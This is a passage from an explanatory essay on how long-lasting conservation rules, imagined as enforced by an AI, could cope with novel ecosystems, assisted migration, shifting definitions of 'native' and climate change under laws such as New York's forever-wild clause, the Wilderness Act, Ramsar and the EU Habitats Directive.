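The four comparisons shared just under half of the variation in their scores. One grassy site scored 0.05 in both comparisons across time, but 0.14 and 0.15 against other sites of the same period. The comparisons across time included the site's own sample from the other period, which probably explains the low scores. Staples and colleagues think the higher scores mainly reflect a shortage of samples from similar grassland. An enforcer could mistake such a gap in the data for a change in the ecosystem. Scores also tended to be lower when the researchers sorted the pollen by plant family rather than by genus, much as in the example of the two oaks.

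As with fossil pollen, calling something "novel" rather than scoring its novelty requires a cut-off. *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change* treats present and future conditions as equivalent if they are less than 10% dissimilar. The researchers chose 10% because it distinguished some conditions without making every pair look different. *The Late Quaternary Extinctions Gave Rise to Functionally Novel Herbivore Assemblages* counts a group of plant-eating animals as novel if it has changed enough to belong to a different class. That cut-off has a clearer rationale, but it depends on how someone drew the classes, as does judging that an ecosystem has collapsed.

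A machine can therefore easily check a novelty score once the drafters have fixed all these choices. The choices have the same problems as a historical baseline, and the drafters must also decide which other places belong in the comparison.

### What the global maps measure

Global maps show where conditions are likely to produce novel ecosystems. Nobody has surveyed every ecosystem on Earth to see which ones are novel. *Widespread ecological novelty across the terrestrial biosphere* (Kerr, Ordonez and colleagues, 2025) maps three drivers: climate change, the loss of animals (defaunation) and disruption to the mix of plant species. It combines them into a measure of total exposure, which was high across 58% of the land area. Climate change and the loss of animals contributed most globally, though the balance varied between climatic regions.

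Exposure was high in 58% of the map cells inside protected areas and in 56% of those inside key biodiversity areas, which are sites especially important for species, whether or not they are legally protected. Legal protection doesn't seem to be associated with lower exposure. Reserves may still help against hunting or introduced plants, because the figures don't measure how exposed the same land would be without protection.

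In a preprint from October 2026, Kerr, Svenning and five co-authors compared the same exposure data with the distribution of threatened land vertebrates. They used the Red List of species and the LIFE metric, which estimates how changes in land use affect extinctions. Areas with many threatened species and high conservation value had highly novel conditions in every region of the world, especially in the tropics. Exposure was highest in Southeast Asia. The exposed area was largest for birds, while amphibians had the most threatened species living in highly novel conditions. Climate was the main driver in the hotspots, although disrupted plant communities affected amphibians disproportionately.

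The preprint reuses the 2025 maps, so it doesn't independently confirm the 58%. But it matters to drafters because a rule that removed protection from places with highly novel conditions would remove protection from many of the places where threatened animals live.

Projected figures are even higher. Ordóñez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a novel biosphere in 2300*, looked for three warning signs: combinations of climate conditions that don't exist today, climates that move faster than species can migrate, and environmental patterns that diverge. They estimate that without rapid cuts in emissions, novel ecosystems could cover over 50% of the land by 2100 and over 80% by 2300.

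*Projected future climatic forcing on the global distribution of vegetation types* (Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower figure. It projects that by 2500, under an intermediate emissions scenario, up to 40% of land will no longer have a climate that suits its present biome. The two results are compatible because they measure different changes. A forest can become a familiar kind of grassland, a change of biome that produces nothing novel. It can also remain a forest but have a mixture of trees that has never existed before.

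All of these figures describe exposure or projected conditions. ScienceNordic's *Earth set for large-scale wildlife reshuffle* made the same point about an earlier study by Ordóñez, which mapped the conditions that new groups of species need to appear but didn't predict specifically how or when they would. An old forest in a highly exposed map cell can keep most of its original species for a century. To identify a novel ecosystem under the 2013 definition, an enforcer would also need a survey showing that the community differs from its past, and evidence that it sustains itself. Under the older threshold condition, the enforcer would have to show that the community can't return to its earlier state.

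Claire Wright and colleagues reviewed more than 200 observed examples of novelty driven by climate change, at levels from microorganisms to landscapes, according to the University of Victoria's *Ecological novelty and climate change*. The examples show that novelty occurs in many kinds of systems, but not what share of the world's ecosystems is novel. An earlier study by Staples and co-authors, *Emergence patterns of locally novel plant communities driven by past climate change*, used a more systematic record, fossil pollen, to compare plant communities with their own local past. Novelty stayed at the low level typical of the time since the last ice age until about 300 years ago, and has been higher since.

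Wright's review includes a series of photographs of Jasper National Park in Canada dating back to 1915. The earliest show open land with scattered trees. A dense lodgepole pine forest then grew there, beetles killed much of it from the early 2000s, and a severe fire burned it in 2024. No one could have predicted this sequence in detail from exposure data. The photographs show a large change, but they can't show whether the burned slopes have crossed a threshold, because the open land of 1915 could conceivably return.

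### Excluding, restoring or protecting novelty

A permanent rule could exclude novel ecosystems, require people to restore them to their earlier state, or protect them like any other ecosystem.

The pine statute could have protected only ecosystems with a novelty score below 0.3, measured against their own past. The plateau would then lose its protection by 2130, when its score was 0.60, even if nobody had ever broken the rule, and a company could bulldoze the oaks. Such a rule would also let anyone fell the more than 100 groves of non-native eucalyptus where monarch butterflies spend the winter on the coast of California. The monarchs use these groves because only a few of their original roosts in native Monterey pines remain.

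Excluding novel ecosystems also rewards damage, as Simberloff and co-authors feared. A rancher could overgraze a protected grassland until lovegrass replaced it, and the rule would no longer apply. The drafters could deny the exemption to whoever caused the change, but the enforcer might have to prove the cause decades later, when the land belongs to someone who did nothing wrong.

A duty to restore removes this incentive, because the rancher would have to pay for restoration instead of being free to use the land. It also best fits the critics' view that restoration works more often than people assume. But an enforcing AI might apply the duty to everything. It would fell the eucalyptus groves that monarchs live in. In Wales it would dig up the Welsh mudwort, a tiny plant that grows in only a few isolated places there. British law protects the mudwort, but it probably came from eastern North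 America in ships' ballast. In Brazil the AI would keep planting trees in the várzeas. A human agency would give up or run out of money after enough saplings died, but an AI might never stop. Drafters could exempt changes caused by the climate, as some existing laws do, but this wouldn't save the eucalyptus or the mudwort, because people brought both.

Protecting whatever grows without intensive management would save all of these, and nobody could free land for development by degrading it. Lyon, Gordon and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this approach in *Life on New Earth*. They argue that the projected loss of some biomes can also be read as a change to different ones, since other living communities would replace them rather than barren land. They also report that the average number of species at monitored sites has stayed about the same, even though the mix of species has been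 changing faster. This is a fair correction to the idea that all change is decline, but a weaker case for protecting every new community, because a species count gives a widespread weed the same weight as a plant that grows nowhere else.

Full protection for novel ecosystems would also stop people from improving them. A charity restoring native grasses to the desert would be destroying protected lovegrass. The rule would also protect two floating invasive plants from South America that dominate the water under the trees in a Louisiana swamp forest. The British Ecological Society raises the possibility that novel ecosystems could become "bridgeheads" from which invasive species spread.

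In *Navigating ecological novelty towards planetary stewardship*, Svenning, McGeoch and colleagues (2024) point out that species that persist after the climate stops suiting them, as the hill pines do, can produce unprecedented but temporary communities. They call novel ecosystems "self-developing", which they consider more realistic than "self-maintaining". A rule that required the plateau to keep its 20% of pines after 2130 would repeat the mistake of the 2030 baseline.

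Under each of the three options, one label determines both whether people may destroy a site and what the enforcer should do to it. A statute could separate these questions by extending a fixed reserve's ban on clearing and building to all unmanaged land, however novel, and leaving the treatment of newly arrived species to a later decision. For that, Svenning and colleagues recommend the resist–accept–direct framework, in which managers choose whether to fight a change, accept it or steer it, considering a species' likely effects and whether intervention is feasible. Kelz, Heger and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change drives ecological novelty and new social challenges*, similarly want strategies that allow for accepting change.

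Managers could resist lovegrass where native grasses still survive and accept the oaks on the plateau. They could steer how the eucalyptus groves change by keeping the sunny, sheltered spots that monarchs need and encouraging native shrubs under the trees. None of these choices follows from a novelty score, so somebody would need the authority to make them.

That body could still use the score to decide when to investigate. Staples and colleagues treat high scores as flags for further investigation, which might uncover a change in land use or just a gap in the data. On the plateau, the slow replacement of pines by oaks should raise the score gradually over decades. If it jumped from 0.1 to 0.4 in two years, more likely explanations would be fire, disease, logging or a faulty survey, and the AI should find out which before anyone decides what to do about the forest.

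## What translocation trials and surveys show about assisted migration

On the pine plateau, birds carried seed to colder hills 150 kilometres away. Many real species have no such help, but people could move them. Ecologists call it assisted migration when people deliberately move a species or population to a place that should suit it as the climate changes. Williams and Dumroese (2013), in *Growing Assisted Migration*, trace the idea to 1985 and report that it has attracted attention since 2007. Assisted migration is a particular problem for a rule that defines an ecosystem by a list of native species. An enforcing AI that finds a truck full of saplings from the south can't tell from a list of names alone whether to stop the truck.

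The term covers three practices:

- People can move populations within a species' present range, for example by planting seed from its warm edge in a colder part. Foresters often call this assisted gene flow.
- They can move a species just beyond its range, to land it might have reached by itself with more time or fewer farms in the way.
- They can move a species far beyond its range, to another continent or to a region whose plants and animals have little in common with those at home.

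An enforcer that checked only species names wouldn't detect a move within a species' range, because the species would already be on the list in both places. Hoegh-Guldberg et al. (2008) thought some of these moves might carry little risk, such as bringing heat-tolerant staghorn corals to cooler reefs that have lost their own. Most of the dispute is about moving species outside their range.

### Extinction risk against invasion risk

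In 2007 Jason McLachlan, Jessica Hellmann and Mark Schwartz described three policies: moving species readily to prevent extinctions, refusing to move them because of the danger to other species, and moving them only under constraints. The case for moving them is that some species will otherwise have nowhere to live. A mountain plant that spreads uphill as the climate warms can reach the summit and have no higher ground left, and a North African species would have to cross the Mediterranean to follow its climate.

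Hoegh-Guldberg and co-authors turned this case into a decision tree. If a species is at low risk from climate change, managers continue with ordinary conservation. If the risk is moderate, they connect habitats and reduce other pressures. If it is high, they move the species, provided that a move is feasible and its benefits outweigh its costs. Otherwise they can build habitat the species may reach by itself, such as an artificial reef at a higher latitude, or store its seeds, eggs or sperm. The tree applies only to moves within the same broad biogeographic region, an area with similar groups of organisms. Hoegh-Guldberg and co-authors explicitly did not propose moving rhinos to Arizona or polar bears to Antarctica. They argued that most major pests came from moves between continents, onto islands or between distinct regions of one continent.

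Ricciardi and Simberloff argued in *Assisted colonization is not a viable conservation strategy* (2009) that moving a species within one continent isn't necessarily safe. They analysed 204 introductions of 152 mammal species that had become established. At least 15% of the species moved within a continent had reduced the numbers of some native species, a lower rate than for species moved between continents or to remote islands. In California and the Great Lakes, however, freshwater fish from the same continent did severe harm about as often as fish from other continents.

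Introductions meant to help wildlife have also caused such harm. Conservationists brought American red squirrels to Newfoundland as food for the declining pine marten. The squirrels ate the spruce cones that a local bird, the Newfoundland red crossbill, depended on, and the crossbill almost died out. Wildlife managers released shrimp into Flathead Lake in Montana to feed salmon. The shrimp spent the day on the lake bottom, where the salmon couldn't catch them, and competed with the salmon for food. The salmon population crashed, and then the population of eagles that ate the salmon crashed too.

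Ricciardi and Simberloff concluded that assisted migration was "ecological roulette". A species that is threatened in its native range can still become invasive elsewhere. The Australian paperbark tree, which they describe as threatened in Australia, is one of the most damaging invasive plants in Florida. Harm can also take decades to appear. A Japanese smelt released into Californian reservoirs in 1959 seemed harmless until 35 years later, when it began to interbreed with the endangered delta smelt.

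The 15% figure may overstate the future risk from assisted migration, because people presumably introduced most of those mammals for hunting, fur or other purposes, without the screening that Hoegh-Guldberg and co-authors want. But it counts only recorded harm, so it could also be too low.

A hypothetical example helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a plant has a 60% chance of dying out if it stays where it is and a 20% chance if people move it, and that moving it has a 5% chance of wiping out one other species. The expected loss is 0.6 species if the plant stays and 0.25 (0.2 + 0.05) if people move it. Moving it would be the worse choice only if the chance of wiping out the other species exceeded 40%. But if there were a 5% chance of wiping out ten other species, the expected loss from moving the plant would be 0.7 (0.2 + 0.5), and it should stay.

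Ricciardi and Simberloff would reject the calculation because nobody knows these probabilities, and comparing two illusory numbers creates false certainty. That's a fair objection to presenting the result as precise. But a ban also depends on a guess that the harm is large or likely enough to justify letting some species die out. Schlaepfer, Helenbrook and colleagues (2009), in *Assisted colonization*, responded to Ricciardi and Simberloff by calling for an evaluation of the contrasting actions, and the values behind them, under uncertainty. Fazey and Fischer (2009), in *Assisted colonization is a techno-fix*, sided with the critics and worried that attention to such schemes would make policymakers and the public too optimistic.

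The debate has since moved towards better risk assessment. *Ecological Risk-Benefit Analysis for Assisted Colonization* (D'Andrea, Barabás and colleagues, 2025) treats moving a species outside its indigenous range as one of the few options left for some species. That seems right for individual cases, but the risks add up. If an AI moved 1,000 species, each with a 5% risk of causing harm, about 50 introductions would be harmful on average, and some of the harm might not show up for decades.

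### Two butterflies in two quarries

A species may be missing from a place because the climate is unsuitable or because the species hasn't arrived yet. Willis, Hill and colleagues (2009), in *Assisted colonization in a changing climate*, tested this with two butterflies in northern England. They chose sites with the right habitat and a climate they predicted would be suitable. In the summer of 1999 they caught about 400 small skippers in North Yorkshire and released them the next day in a quarry in Northumberland, about 35 km north of the species' range. They added 200 more in 2000. In July 2000 they released about 500 marbled whites in a quarry in County Durham, about 65 km beyond that species' range.

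Until 2006 the researchers regularly searched both quarries and all suitable habitat within three or four kilometres. The small skippers occupied 0.17 hectares in the first year and 3.64 hectares after six years. The marbled whites spread from 7.2 to 17.8 hectares, and the number of butterflies per kilometre of survey route rose from 6 to 14. Both populations were still there in 2008.

This is good evidence that both species could have lived further north than they did. Most individuals of both species stayed within 1 km of their release site, a spread of less than 170 metres a year, compared with a global average climate velocity of about 420 metres a year. One release may therefore not be enough for a species to keep up with the changing climate, and an enforcer that permitted one move might have to permit another a few decades later.

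The measurements show that the butterflies survived and multiplied, but not whether they displaced other species. Chris Thomas, one of the researchers, said in the University of York's account (2009) that such moves might be a cost-effective tool "providing there is little risk".

The butterflies were also easy cases, because the team could catch hundreds of each. A nearly extinct species has too few individuals to remove that many, and small releases from shrinking populations tend to fail. In a 1989 survey of bird and mammal translocations, Brad Griffith and colleagues found that 86% succeeded for native game species but only 44% for threatened or otherwise sensitive ones. Ricciardi and Simberloff cite the survey and warn that if assisted migration works best before a species declines, there will be pressure to use it long before it is a last resort.

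### Florida torreya

The best-known case of assisted migration involves Florida torreya, a conifer that was already in severe decline. It grows wild only in ravines and on slopes along one river in northern Florida and a neighbouring corner of Georgia. Negrón-Ortiz (2026), in *Torreya taxifolia (Florida torreya) 5-Year Review*, a report for the US Fish and Wildlife Service, puts the population before the 1950s at over 600,000 trees. About 861 wild trees are left, most of them sprouts from old stumps. A fungus causes cankers on the trees, and a hurricane in 2018 destroyed most of the canopy that shaded them. Between 2020 and 2024, surveyors saw only about 26 wild trees with cones. The last known wild seedling died in 2022.

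A volunteer group, the Torreya Guardians, has been planting the tree further north since 2008. *Learnings on Torreya taxifolia assisted migration* (Barlow, 2025), by the group's founder, reports that planted trees now produce plenty of seed as far north as Cleveland, Ohio. When the temperature there fell to about −21°C in January 2025, the trees suffered some damage to needles and branch tips on the windward side. Browsing animals and heavy clay soils have killed many plantings elsewhere. Barlow considers the species very unlikely to become invasive, because squirrels spread its seeds less than 100 metres in a generation.

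Official efforts have been more cautious. In 2010 the Fish and Wildlife Service asked an advisory panel to consider a pilot project, and the panel voted it down. Torreya Guardians' *Comments on Endangered Species Act Regulations 2018* (2018) records that the group's two representatives cast the only votes in favour. The Atlanta Botanical Garden and Georgia's natural resources department later planted backup collections at two sites in northern Georgia. The garden then found pathogens on seed coats and seedlings and stopped distributing plants and seeds until it could make sure they were disease-free. Canker has since appeared on the trees at one of the sites, Vogel State Park. Negrón-Ortiz warns that the fungus could spread into the southern Appalachians and infect other threatened trees.

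Barlow replies that the fungus is also present at the Biltmore Estate in North Carolina, about 480 km north of the native range, and does little damage there. According to Trees and Shrubs Online, the torreyas planted at Biltmore in the 1890s and 1939 have thrived, with some reaching 15 metres and many self-sown seedlings around them. Barlow thinks the fungus harms torreyas only when heat or drought has already weakened them.

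The Biltmore plantings are fairly strong evidence that torreya can live and reproduce in the mountains of North Carolina, with or without the fungus. They are much weaker evidence about the effects on other trees. The volunteers look mainly at their own plantings, have an obvious stake in the result, and tend some of the trees as they would a garden. No one has surveyed the neighbouring species for the fungus, so the plantings look like a success for torreya, but any harm to the surrounding forest is unknown.

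### Seed from warmer places

Foresters have far better data on moves within a species' range, because they run provenance trials. They plant seed from many populations of one tree species side by side at sites with different climates, and measure survival and growth for decades. In 1974 Keith Illingworth's team in British Columbia began planting lodgepole pines from 140 populations at about 60 sites. Tongli Wang and colleagues used the results in 2006 to predict that mild warming would increase growth slightly and that warming of more than about 3°C would reduce it substantially in the south of the province. Planting seed better matched to the new climate could offset part of the loss. From 2009 the province added a trial of 15 tree species at 48 sites between the Yukon and California.

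British Columbia now has guidelines that match seed to a site by climate. Boyce, Hamann and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Conservation of Trailing‐Edge Populations for Future Climate‐Resilient Forests*, cite an estimate that tree populations in North America already lag behind their historical climates by about 310 km in latitude or 140 metres in elevation. They looked for populations of the continent's 100 most common tree species at the warm or dry edge of each species' range, where trees may have inherited a tolerance of heat or drought that others will soon need. They identified the Great Lakes basin and eastern Canada as promising places to plant trees from these populations.

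Boyce and colleagues matched seed to the climate of the 2050s instead of 2100, because trees suited to the end of the century might die of frost if planted now. A permanent rule would therefore need a procedure that picks a new destination for a population every few decades, rather than naming a single correct one.

The study also used old maps to decide what counted as a population. Trees had to appear in forest inventories and grow inside the species' historical range, as mapped by the botanist Elbert Little, or within 50 km of it. This filter is a sensible way to keep errors and garden trees out of a dataset, but a permanent rule that used it would never count trees 60 km beyond the old range, even if the species was thriving there and dying everywhere else.

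### What foresters would plant

Whether assisted migration happens will depend a great deal on the people who plant trees. Csilléry et al. (2026, preprint) surveyed 743 forestry practitioners and researchers across Europe about 30 tree species. The practitioners' preference for planting a species depended strongly on where it came from.

| Origin of the tree | Practitioners' preference for planting it |
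|---|---|
| Native to the area | 85.2% |
| European, but from outside its local native range | 60.7% |
| Not European | 39.6% |

The figures are model estimates adjusted for differences among respondents, not raw vote counts. The foresters' preference falls by 24.5 percentage points at the edge of the local range and by another 21.1 at the edge of Europe. The two drops are similar, even though planting an oak from the next country is ecologically very different from planting a conifer from another continent.

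Practitioners who had seen more damage from climate change were willing to plant a broader range of species. Those who knew more about ecology and evolution, or who managed forests mainly for conservation, preferred native species more strongly, as did the researchers. These are associations, so they don't show that experience, knowledge or management goals caused the preferences. Respondents worried most that a species might be invasive or susceptible to disease. They mentioned the risk of importing pests and pathogens less often, although that risk stopped the official torreya plantings.

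The wider public may be more accepting, at least of small animals in parks. In a small British survey by Reiss (2026), in *The Zebra in Your Back Yard!*, more than half of respondents favoured using urban green space to conserve non-native animals such as tortoises and bee-eaters. This doesn't show that they would also accept replacing a forest.

These surveys suggest that foresters will give the word "native" a lot of weight if drafters leave it undefined, though none of the surveys can establish which trees will survive.

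### Native since when, and to where

Whether a species counts as native can depend on the date used as the baseline. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Camacho and McLachlan, 2021) gives the example of black spruce, which grows in formerly glaciated parts of Canada today but in glacial times thrived in what is now the south-eastern United States. A list dated to the ice age would make it native in the Southeast and an invader in Canada. Camacho and McLachlan use the case to question how American states treat the black locust, which is native to the Ozarks and the southern Appalachians. Eight eastern states restrict its movement or encourage people to eradicate it. Under one high-emissions projection, it becomes rare or extinct in the western part of its native range by 2100, while its main habitat shifts towards the Northeast and Midwest, including states that now treat it as invasive.

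Four butterfly species in England show that the date is only part of the problem. Researchers carried the marbled whites to the Durham quarry. Countryside Jobs' *Mediterranean butterfly spotted in the UK for the first time* (2025) reports that the southern small white, which had been moving north through Europe for over a decade, turned up in Suffolk and County Durham. BBC News' *Rare butterfly spotted for first time since 1850* describes a silver-washed fritillary on the edge of Northumberland, in a region where the species died out in the nineteenth century. The chequered skipper died out in England in 1976, and ecologists brought some from Belgium to a Northamptonshire wood in 2018, according to BBC News' *Reintroduction of butterfly in England a 'success'*.

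| Butterfly | In England in 1950? | In that part of England in 1950? | Arrived without human transport? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver-washed fritillary, Northumberland | Yes | No | Apparently |
| Marbled white, County Durham | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Chequered skipper, Northamptonshire | Yes | Yes | No |
| Southern small white, County Durham | No | No | Apparently |

Each column is a reasonable test of whether a species is native, and none of the butterflies passes all three. An AI that applied the national test would treat the southern small white as an intruder, though a director of the charity Butterfly Conservation called its arrival "really exciting". If it applied the transport test instead, it would remove the chequered skippers, whose return the same charity organised.

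The transport test is hard to apply consistently, though it looks the most natural. The US National Park Service counts a species as exotic if it occupies parkland "directly or indirectly" because of human activities. Camacho and McLachlan point out that a species could lose protection under such rules because somebody moved it to save it. "Indirectly" could also cover species that move in response to warming, since people are causing the warming. The barred owl spread west across North America by itself, but it used trees that grew on the Great Plains because of human settlement. According to Yale e360's *Native species or invasive?*, wildlife officials launched a $5 million campaign in 2015 to shoot thousands of barred owls in the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owls there.

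Suppose an enforcing AI finds a torreya seedling in the woods near Biltmore, where a squirrel buried the seed. If the rule lists the trees that grew in the county in 1890, torreya isn't on it, and the seedling is a breach. If the list dates from 1950, torreya could be on it, because the Biltmore trees were already growing by then, in which case the seedling is allowed. If the rule protects endangered species wherever they grow, the AI should protect the seedling. If the rule forbids people to remove listed species but doesn't mention arrivals, the seedling's arrival is neutral. Measurements couldn't show which of these rules the drafters should have written.

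Franz Essl and colleagues propose adding a category, "neonatives", for species that have moved beyond their 1950 ranges in response to environmental change. These species might need protection as natives do, but might also cause the same kinds of disruption as alien species. The category would help with the oaks on the plateau, but it still depends on a date, and the enforcer would still have to decide how to treat each species in it.

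Others would disregard a species' origin altogether. Mark Davis, a biologist at Macalester College, told Yale e360 that species should be judged by their effects, whoever or whatever moved them. James Russell, a conservation biologist at the University of Auckland, called disregarding origin "denialism" and cited rats that people accidentally released on a New Zealand island, where they decimated the land birds. Simberloff firmly opposes assisted migration but sees a "huge" difference between a fish that swims into cooler water and a rodent that people ship to a remote island. The entomologist Doug Tallamy expects climate migrants to do less harm because the species they evolved with will move with them. That is doubtful as a general rule, given how differently species have been moving.

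Davis is right that a species' effects matter more than its origin, since the crossbill would have been no better off if the squirrels had reached Newfoundland by themselves. But effects are much harder to check than origins. An AI that waited for proof of harm would have left the Japanese smelt alone for 35 years, and one that tried to predict harm would run into the problems that Ricciardi and Simberloff describe. Camacho and McLachlan suggest using native status as a rebuttable presumption, a default that holds until someone shows it is wrong in a particular case. That looks like the best use for a species list in a long-lasting rule. The AI could apply the list every day, but somebody would have to be able to overrule it.

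### Permission to cross the line

US law has moved a little in this direction. The Endangered Species Act allows the Fish and Wildlife Service to release "experimental populations" of listed species under looser restrictions than usual, partly so that local landowners will tolerate them. The Service used to be able to release these populations outside a species' probable historical range only if the species' main habitat had become irreversibly unsuitable. Barlow notes that the Service deleted the historical-range standard in the summer of 2023.

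The new rule permits such releases but doesn't require them. The official torreya plantings had not restarted by March 2026, when Negrón-Ortiz reported that the search for disease-free stock was still delaying them. The species' 1986 recovery plan also still defines recovery by its native range. The Service may consider moving torreya to a less endangered category once five reproducing populations exist in secure parts of that range, so the self-sown trees at Biltmore don't count. Because the 2023 change is a regulation, a later administration could reverse it without going to Congress.

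Managers who have a permit must still decide which species to move. In October 2026 a team led by Mark Schwartz, who had argued against moving torreya in 2004 and co-authored the 2007 paper, published a framework to help managers decide whether to introduce a species outside its historical range and how to do it responsibly. UH News' *New framework developed for moving endangered species to safer locations* (2026) reports that the team worked with the Fish and Wildlife Service and gathered views from more than 250 people across the Pacific region, including biologists, land managers and members of Indigenous communities. The framework covers cultural and community values as well as ecological risk, whereas the 2008 decision tree mentions people mainly as a source of costs and constraints.

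Hanna Mounce, who coordinates a project to save Maui's forest birds, said that managers there can't wait for perfect information. The framework gives them a transparent way to decide under uncertainty. An enforcing AI could check that managers had followed such a process and consulted the right people. It couldn't derive their decision from the birds' numbers alone, because the decision also depends on what people on the receiving island will accept.

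The pine statute could have allowed for some of this in its species list by protecting the hill pine wherever it grows, not only on the plateau. Taken literally, that rule would let anyone block a neighbour's building project by planting a pine on the site at night, and landowners might pull up seedlings before the AI noticed them. One answer is the looser protection that US law gives experimental populations. The statute could also have treated species that arrive on their own as residents until the trustees decided otherwise, and required the trustees' approval for planting anything new.

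To apply these clauses, the AI would have to determine how each tree arrived, but after a century a pine from a planted seed looks just like one from a seed that a bird dropped. Anyone who moves a species would therefore have to record what they planted, where and when, and the AI would have to keep those records for as long as it enforced the list.

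## How existing laws have handled climate-driven change

The pine statute is invented, but governments have passed real laws that they meant to last, and one is more than 130 years old. These laws can serve as rough natural experiments because each fixed something, nature then changed, and officials, courts or voters had to decide what the wording now required. People enforced all of these laws, so the results show how people handle old wording, and an enforcing AI might not handle it the same way.

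### New York's "forever wild" clause

In 1894 New York's voters approved a constitutional clause that requires the state's Forest Preserve to be "forever kept as wild forest lands" and forbids anyone to sell, remove or destroy its timber. The preserve now covers more than a million hectares in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains. The clause has no species list or baseline year, so it avoids many of the problems that arose on the pine plateau. If maples replace spruces on a mountainside, the land is still wild forest and the ban on felling still applies.

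Courts have applied the ban strictly. In 1930 New York's highest court blocked a bobsleigh run for the 1932 Winter Olympics because building it would have required felling about 2,500 trees. In 2021 the same court stopped the state from building a network of snowmobile trails. The two sides disagreed about how many trees the trails would destroy. The environmental group that sued counted about 25,000 by including every stem at least an inch thick, while the state counted only stems at least three inches thick and got a much lower number. Even if an AI enforcing the ban could count stems perfectly, someone would still have to define which stems count as trees.

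New York's "forever wild" clause has been harder to apply to storms than to logging. In November 1950 a storm flattened large areas of the Adirondacks. Officials feared fires, and the state's attorney general advised that they could have the fallen timber removed and sold despite the clause. After another large storm in 1995, the state left the fallen trees where they were. The clause's wording was the same both times, but people had changed their minds about what a wild forest should look like after a storm.

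The clause is even less helpful on the hemlock woolly adelgid, an Asian insect that kills hemlocks and that cold winters used to keep out. The state has treated hemlocks in the preserve with insecticide. That seems sensible, but an AI that took "wild" literally might stop the treatment and let the hemlocks die.

New Yorkers can amend the clause if two successive legislatures and then a statewide vote approve the change. They have amended it to allow ski slopes and a motorway, and in November 2025 to allow an Olympic sports complex that the state had already expanded on protected land. The procedure is slow, but it has worked for over a century, and each exemption has been specific and public.

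### Wilderness and the burnt sequoias

The US Wilderness Act of 1964 is the best-known attempt to define a protected ecosystem by natural process, meaning ecological change without human interference. It describes wilderness as a place where "the earth and its community of life are untrammeled by man" ("untrammeled" means unrestrained). The act also requires agencies to preserve an area's natural conditions. In 1964 these two requirements seemed to be the same, because people assumed that land would stay natural if left alone. As the climate warms, an agency may have to choose between interfering to preserve the old conditions and letting them disappear.

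Giant sequoias grow naturally only in California's Sierra Nevada, where fires in 2020 and 2021 killed an estimated 13% to 19% of the world's large sequoias. In 2023 the National Park Service decided to plant seedlings in up to six badly burnt groves in Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks, mostly in designated wilderness. Wilderness Watch and other groups sued over the decision.

The Park Service argued that the fires had been unnaturally severe because people had put out smaller fires for a century, letting fuel build up, and a hotter drought had dried it. It said that in some places the fires had killed the parent trees and too few seedlings were growing to replace them. The opponents answered that sequoias need fire to open their cones, that many seedlings were growing without help, and that a wilderness in which crews choose where the trees grow is no longer untrammelled.

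Surveys can settle part of this dispute by counting seedlings and checking how many survive, but not whether the fires were a natural process. If human influence made the fires so severe, leaving the groves alone preserves the results of human interference. But by that reasoning hardly any change in a warming world is natural, and an enforcer could justify almost any repair. If the fires count as natural, the enforcer must accept the loss of a grove that would probably have survived in a cooler climate with more frequent small fires.

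Agencies and courts have not been consistent in similar cases. Nearly all of Isle Royale, an island national park in Lake Superior, is wilderness. Wolves used to reach it over winter ice, which has become rarer, and by 2016 only two inbred wolves were left. The Park Service brought in 19 more in 2018 and 2019. In an Arizona wilderness, the Fish and Wildlife Service built two water tanks for bighorn sheep after their numbers had roughly halved. But in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had failed to show why the tanks were necessary when it could have tried other measures, such as restricting hunting.

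That case depended on a clause that forbids roads, motor vehicles, aircraft landings and structures in wilderness unless they are the minimum necessary to administer it. An AI could enforce this list more easily than any other part of the act, since it could detect a helicopter or a new road within minutes. The list would still apply if every species moved. The idea of natural process explains why Congress wanted these bans, but it isn't enough to determine whether someone may plant a sequoia. A permanent rule based on natural process would therefore need a list of forbidden acts and somebody with the authority to allow exceptions.

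### Wetlands with numerical limits

The Ramsar Convention, a 1971 treaty on wetlands, protects the "ecological character" of wetlands that governments put on an international list. Governments must report if that character changes because of "technological developments, pollution or other human interference". In 2005 the member countries defined ecological character as the combination of components, processes and benefits that characterise a wetland at a given point in time. That point is usually the date of listing, so each site has its own baseline.

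A country can list a wetland that is already in decline. Australia listed the Coorong and the lakes at the mouth of the Murray River in 1985, and a 2006 description of the site found that its condition had been deteriorating for decades before the listing. An AI that held the site to its 1985 state would be preserving an already degraded wetland.

Australia has tried to make the definition measurable with "limits of acceptable change". Experts choose important features of a wetland, such as salinity or the number of waterbirds, and set limits based on how much each has varied. Suppose a marsh had between 24,000 and 40,000 waterbirds in the ten years before its listing, and the limit is breached if the count is below 20,000 for three years in a row. An ordinary dry year wouldn't breach the limit, which is an improvement on a fixed target.

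If a drier climate then cuts the numbers by a third, the normal range becomes 16,000 to 27,000. The numbers will fall below the limit during some dry spells even if nobody nearby has done anything wrong. Officials could lower the limit to 13,000, but then a farmer could drain part of the marsh in a good year without breaking the limit. Australian site descriptions partly deal with this by treating a broken limit as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the wetland's character has changed, and an enforcing AI would need the same instruction.

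The investigation would often find two causes. During the drought of the 2000s, Lake Alexandrina, near the mouth of the Murray, fell to about a metre below sea level, exposing soils that turned acidic in the air. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, estimated in 2008 that people's use of water upstream had reduced the average flow at the river's mouth by 61%. The drought was severe, but the lake would have entered it with much more water if irrigators had taken less. The treaty's reference to "human interference" clearly covers the irrigation. It is less clear whether it also covers a drought made worse by global emissions, which a single country can do little about.

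### Habitat types in Europe

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 defines protected ecosystems by type. It lists 233 habitat types, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on Natura 2000 and climate change* (2026). Countries must protect the best examples of these in Natura 2000, a network of more than 27,000 sites that covers 18.6% of the EU's land.

The aim is "favourable conservation status". A habitat type has this status when its natural range and the area it covers are stable or growing, it has the structure and functions it needs in the long term and will probably keep them, and its typical species are doing well. Only 15% of habitat types had this status in the last published EU assessment, for 2013–2018.

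Climate change can make a habitat type fail all three tests in one country while the same type does well in another. The Commission's guidance, released in March 2026 and published in the EU's Official Journal in July, explains what countries may do in that case.

| What happens | What a country may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rising seas squeeze a saltmarsh against existing infrastructure | Lower the target for the marsh's area | No reasonable measure would let the marsh spread inland |
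| Beech gradually replaces a protected spruce forest | Accept the beech forest | The climate caused the change, not avoidable human pressure |
| A habitat's range moves to another country | Lower its reference values, even to zero | Robust evidence shows that the old values are out of reach |
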